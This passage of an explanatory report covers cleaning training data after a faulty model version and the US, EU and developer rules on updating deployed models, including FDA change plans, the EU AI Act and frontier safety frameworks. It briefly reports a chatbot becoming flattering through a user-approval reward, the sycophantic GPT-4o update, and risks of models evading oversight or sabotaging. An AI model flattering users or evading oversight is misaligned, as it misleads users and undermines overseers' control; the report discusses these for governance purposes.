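| Candidates trained from its weights | They may inherit the fault |
| Drift statistics and test baselines from the period | They would make faulty behaviour look normal |

The operator has to select reports by when the filter sorted the message and which version sorted it. Selecting them by arrival date would include two weeks of late reports about the bad version's decisions. A fault confined to a staged release is easier to clean up if each log entry records the version. If the inputs were sound and only 20% of the mail went to the bad version, the operator can keep the labels for the other 80%.

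Engineers often won't know exactly when a fault began, and the alarm may have come late. They should therefore roll back to the last date with good evidence that the data were sound. In the flight-delay experiment, the drift detector flagged the subtle corruption only after 4,167 records.

A bad version of a chatbot can keep affecting the training data after a rollback. Conversations that began before the rollback still contain its replies, and a note it saved to memory can shape a new conversation weeks later. The operator should keep both kinds of conversation out of training until someone has checked them. A user's opening question to the bad version is usually safe to keep, provided that no saved memory influenced it and the operator discards the answer and its rating.

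Engineers can store the data they hold back instead of deleting it. Once the counter works again, they may be able to recount the links in the stored messages and have people label a sample. Complaints about the bad version are also useful in an approval test, since they show what the old test missed. Engineers should keep that test's examples out of the training data, or the next model could pass because it had learned the answers.

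Quarantine removes the bad examples but leaves the process that produced them. If a reward for user approval made a chatbot flattering, cleaning the dataset only delays the problem until new ratings arrive. The operator also has to correct the reward or labelling rule. They then have to train one candidate with the automatic trigger switched off and compare it with a fixed baseline from before the fault. If the candidate still shows the fault, the operator has either missed some of the bad data or misidentified the cause, and should leave the trigger off.

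## Legal rules for changing a model after release

After cleaning the training data, an operator also needs to know, before resuming the loop, which changes the law allows without new approval. This depends on what the model does and who supervises it.

| Rules | Changes allowed without fresh approval | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Those in a plan that the regulator has authorised, and minor ones | In force |
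| EU high-risk systems | Those the provider fixed in advance, and others that affect neither compliance nor purpose | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU general-purpose models | All, but the provider must keep its documents and risk assessments current | In force |
| US bank models | All, but the bank should validate its models | Guidance that regulators can't enforce |
| AI developers' safety policies | Mostly those that don't make the model much more capable | Largely voluntary |

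### Medical devices in the United States

A manufacturer normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. That rule would make frequent retraining impractical, so in December 2022 Congress let the agency authorise changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application. It can then make the authorised changes without applying again, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

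Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, names the three parts of a plan. For software that warns hospital staff about deteriorating patients, they might contain the following:

- **Planned modifications.** The manufacturer will retrain the model every six months on new records to reduce false alarms. The inputs and the medical purpose will stay the same.
- **Protocol.** This sets out how staff will collect and label data, train a candidate, test it and release it. A candidate might have to catch at least 90% of deteriorations and raise no more false alarms than the current version in any age group.
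- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

If the manufacturer later wants the software to predict strokes as well, it needs a new application, because the plan covers only false alarms. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says the guidance includes six scenarios showing when a plan is enough. The firm advises companies to make the changes exactly as planned.

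The FDA doesn't rule out automatic updates. It asks manufacturers to state whether software or a person will deploy each change, and whether all devices will get the same version or versions will differ between hospitals. A self-triggered loop can therefore be lawful in a medical device if the agency has authorised its update procedure. But the FDA reviews the procedure rather than each model it produces, so later versions may be used on patients before anyone at the agency has seen them.

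If a manufacturer draws its test records from wards where staff act on the warnings, it will test the candidate model against the same kind of faulty labels it was trained on, as in the simulations by Vaid and colleagues. A sound protocol would therefore require the manufacturer to record which warnings staff acted on and to use the version the FDA originally reviewed as the fixed baseline.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

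The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems with high-risk uses. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these uses include employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Mail filters and most general chatbots fall outside this group. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Providers of most stand-alone systems carry out this assessment themselves.

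The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". It defines this term as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

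A company might sell software that ranks job applicants and retrains each month on employers' hiring decisions. If the company described the monthly retraining and its limits in the first assessment, a new version within those limits needs no further assessment. If the software starts ranking employees for dismissal, its purpose has changed and this exception no longer applies.

Other articles cover the failures that such a loop can cause:

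- Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. The hiring software has this problem, because employers never learn how well the applicants it ranked last would have done. The same article calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate.
- Article 12 requires systems to log events automatically, including those that help to identify a substantial modification. Providers and the businesses using a system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
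- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for tracing gradual drift. An investigator who notices in December that rankings began to change in March may find that the logs from that time have been deleted. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but a general description of monthly retraining isn't enough to identify a bad batch of data.

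None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect before then, on 27 July. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an official EU statement, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The provisions that began to apply on 2 December 2026 have little to do with retraining. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from a Slovenian regulator, lists new prohibitions and a transparency duty for older systems that generate synthetic content.

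The delay also matters because, under Article 111, most systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could release its hiring software in 2027 and keep retraining the same design for years. It isn't clear when retraining would count as a significant design change, so the company would have a reason to keep each update small.

### General-purpose models in the EU

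A provider of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, doesn't need approval to update it. Since August 2025, however, providers have had to keep their technical documentation current, including test results, and give up-to-date information to businesses that build on the model. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm.

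Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a business that retrains another company's model generally becomes a provider, and takes on these duties, only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A nightly update would fall far below that threshold.

A voluntary code of practice explains how providers of the most powerful models can comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company applies it. OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for instance because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It can decide not to update the report if capabilities haven't materially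 changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month.

If a new version went into service every five hours, there could be almost 900 versions between two such reviews. OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, but doesn't promise them for every release. The framework also concerns catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars of damage. It includes harmful manipulation, but mainly influence operations and election interference. A chatbot that slowly became more flattering could do a lot of harm without triggering a new assessment.

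### Models that banks keep updating

Banks have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan and which payments look fraudulent. In 2011, American supervisors issued guidance telling banks to validate material changes to these models and review each model at least once a year. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which does not require a yearly review. The timing of validation now depends on the model's purpose and method, and on how often and how extensively it changes.

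Validation means checking a model's design and data, testing the model, and comparing its predictions with what happened. Banks should normally do this before they first use a model. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely until validation is complete. The agencies also recommend "effective challenge", in which experts independent of the developers examine a model and have enough authority to get it changed.

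A bank with a fraud model that retrains every night might validate the retraining procedure, monitor the results daily, and repeat the full validation whenever it adds a data source or changes the labelling rule. Under the guidance, the bank would also keep an inventory of its models and adequate documentation, but not necessarily anything as detailed as a snapshot of each night's data.

Following the guidance doesn't guarantee that a bank complies with the law. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of other rules. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing, so it doesn't cover a bank's customer-service chatbot.

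The OCC, which supervises national banks and issued the guidance jointly, said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to go further. A separate framework for bank examiners, OCC (2026), does cover AI agents and customer service, with sections on human control, testing, performance monitoring and auditability. Some supervision therefore exists despite the gap in the April guidance.

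### When AI developers retest an updated model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy for managing the most severe risks from their models. All three policies set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and describe when the company will check whether a model has reached them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, with a possible exception for small, low-risk releases. A later version needs another full assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the company believes the change could undermine its case for accepting the risks. Versions count as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run, so a retraining loop could run for years without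 producing a "new" model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks the company hasn't already addressed. Its examples include incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A fine-tuned version of a model that was below the "High" threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have risen significantly.

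Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on regular reports. The company publishes one every three to six months, covering the risks of all its publicly released models. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. A similar rule covers models used only inside the company.

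Many small updates could avoid retesting, depending on what the company compares them with. Suppose each update raises a capability score by one point, and a rise of five points counts as significant. Google DeepMind compares a new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so the fifth update would count as a material increase. Anthropic's trigger for an extra analysis could miss the same rise if the company had published a risk analysis with each update, since each model would be only one point above the last. The next regular report would still cover the resulting model. OpenAI doesn't name a version for comparison. Its thresholds are absolute, so a model that has gradually come close to a threshold should be tested, but someone first has to notice how close it is.

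Anthropic used to have a more direct rule for gradual change. From October 2024 it required a comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated improvements from further training, even if no single improvement was large. It also required one after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. The six-month limit is simple to apply to a retraining loop, because nobody has to judge whether each update is significant.

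A bigger problem is that these triggers mostly respond to greater capability, so they can miss changes in honesty and refusals. OpenAI published its framework on 15 April 2025 and began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o nine days later. That update made the model worse without bringing it closer to a threshold for weapons, hacking or self-improvement. The framework did not require a test for sycophancy, although OpenAI later promised to treat such faults as grounds for blocking a launch.

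The policies do cover some changes in behaviour. Google DeepMind periodically assesses a model's misalignment risk once the model might be able to evade basic oversight, and may consider its tendencies as well as its capabilities. Anthropic's reports include alignment tests. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and would revise its framework. *Path to Astra* shows that OpenAI was still applying the framework's thresholds in September. These measures are aimed mainly at sabotage and loss of human control, so an operator still needs a separate rule for retesting everyday honesty.

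California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a report when they release a substantially modified frontier model. But the law leaves each developer to decide which modifications are substantial and to explain in its own framework how it makes that decision.

### Whether prior approval causes harmful delay

Slow approval can keep a known fault in service. If a spam filter misses a new phishing campaign, customers may lose money while a regulator reviews the fix. Frequent mandatory tests can also lower the quality of testing. Anthropic (2026) reports that its original three-month testing interval led to this problem. One round finished three days late because staff were improving their methods, and the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

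Authorising a plan in advance avoids much of the delay, because the manufacturer waits once instead of before every update. In an emergency, an operator can also roll back to an earlier version or send more cases to people while the new version is being tested. The exception for urgent use in the bank guidance is another compromise.

The rule could also depend on the system. A phishing filter might be allowed to learn new attack patterns automatically within tested limits, while a chatbot would need human approval for any change to its reward or refusal training.

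### Whether companies should write their own rules

A company that writes its own rules can choose tests it expects to pass, or change a commitment that becomes inconvenient. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, criticises Google DeepMind's policy for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Under its original voluntary policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite made the company's specific promises to delay depend partly on what competitors do, and Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July.

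Defenders can reply that developers know their systems best and that detailed legal tests would soon be out of date. A published plan also gives employees and outsiders something to hold the company to. GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the EU have built on such policies. Anthropic has committed to a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. That review doesn't cover whether the procedures kept the risks low, so it only partly answers the objection.

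The FDA's arrangement provides a stronger check than the EU's high-risk rules. The manufacturer writes the plan, but the FDA reviews it before the retraining loop starts and can refuse permission. Under the EU rules, many providers will both write the list of permitted changes and assess it themselves, although authorities can intervene later.

The FDA's method would be harder to apply to a general chatbot. A reviewer can check whether a retrained medical device still serves its stated purpose, but a chatbot has thousands of uses and no single measure of success. A plan for retraining a chatbot would have to list the behaviours that must not change, such as correcting a user's false belief or refusing to help with a weapon, and set a test and a minimum score for each. Someone other than the developer would need the power to reject those choices.
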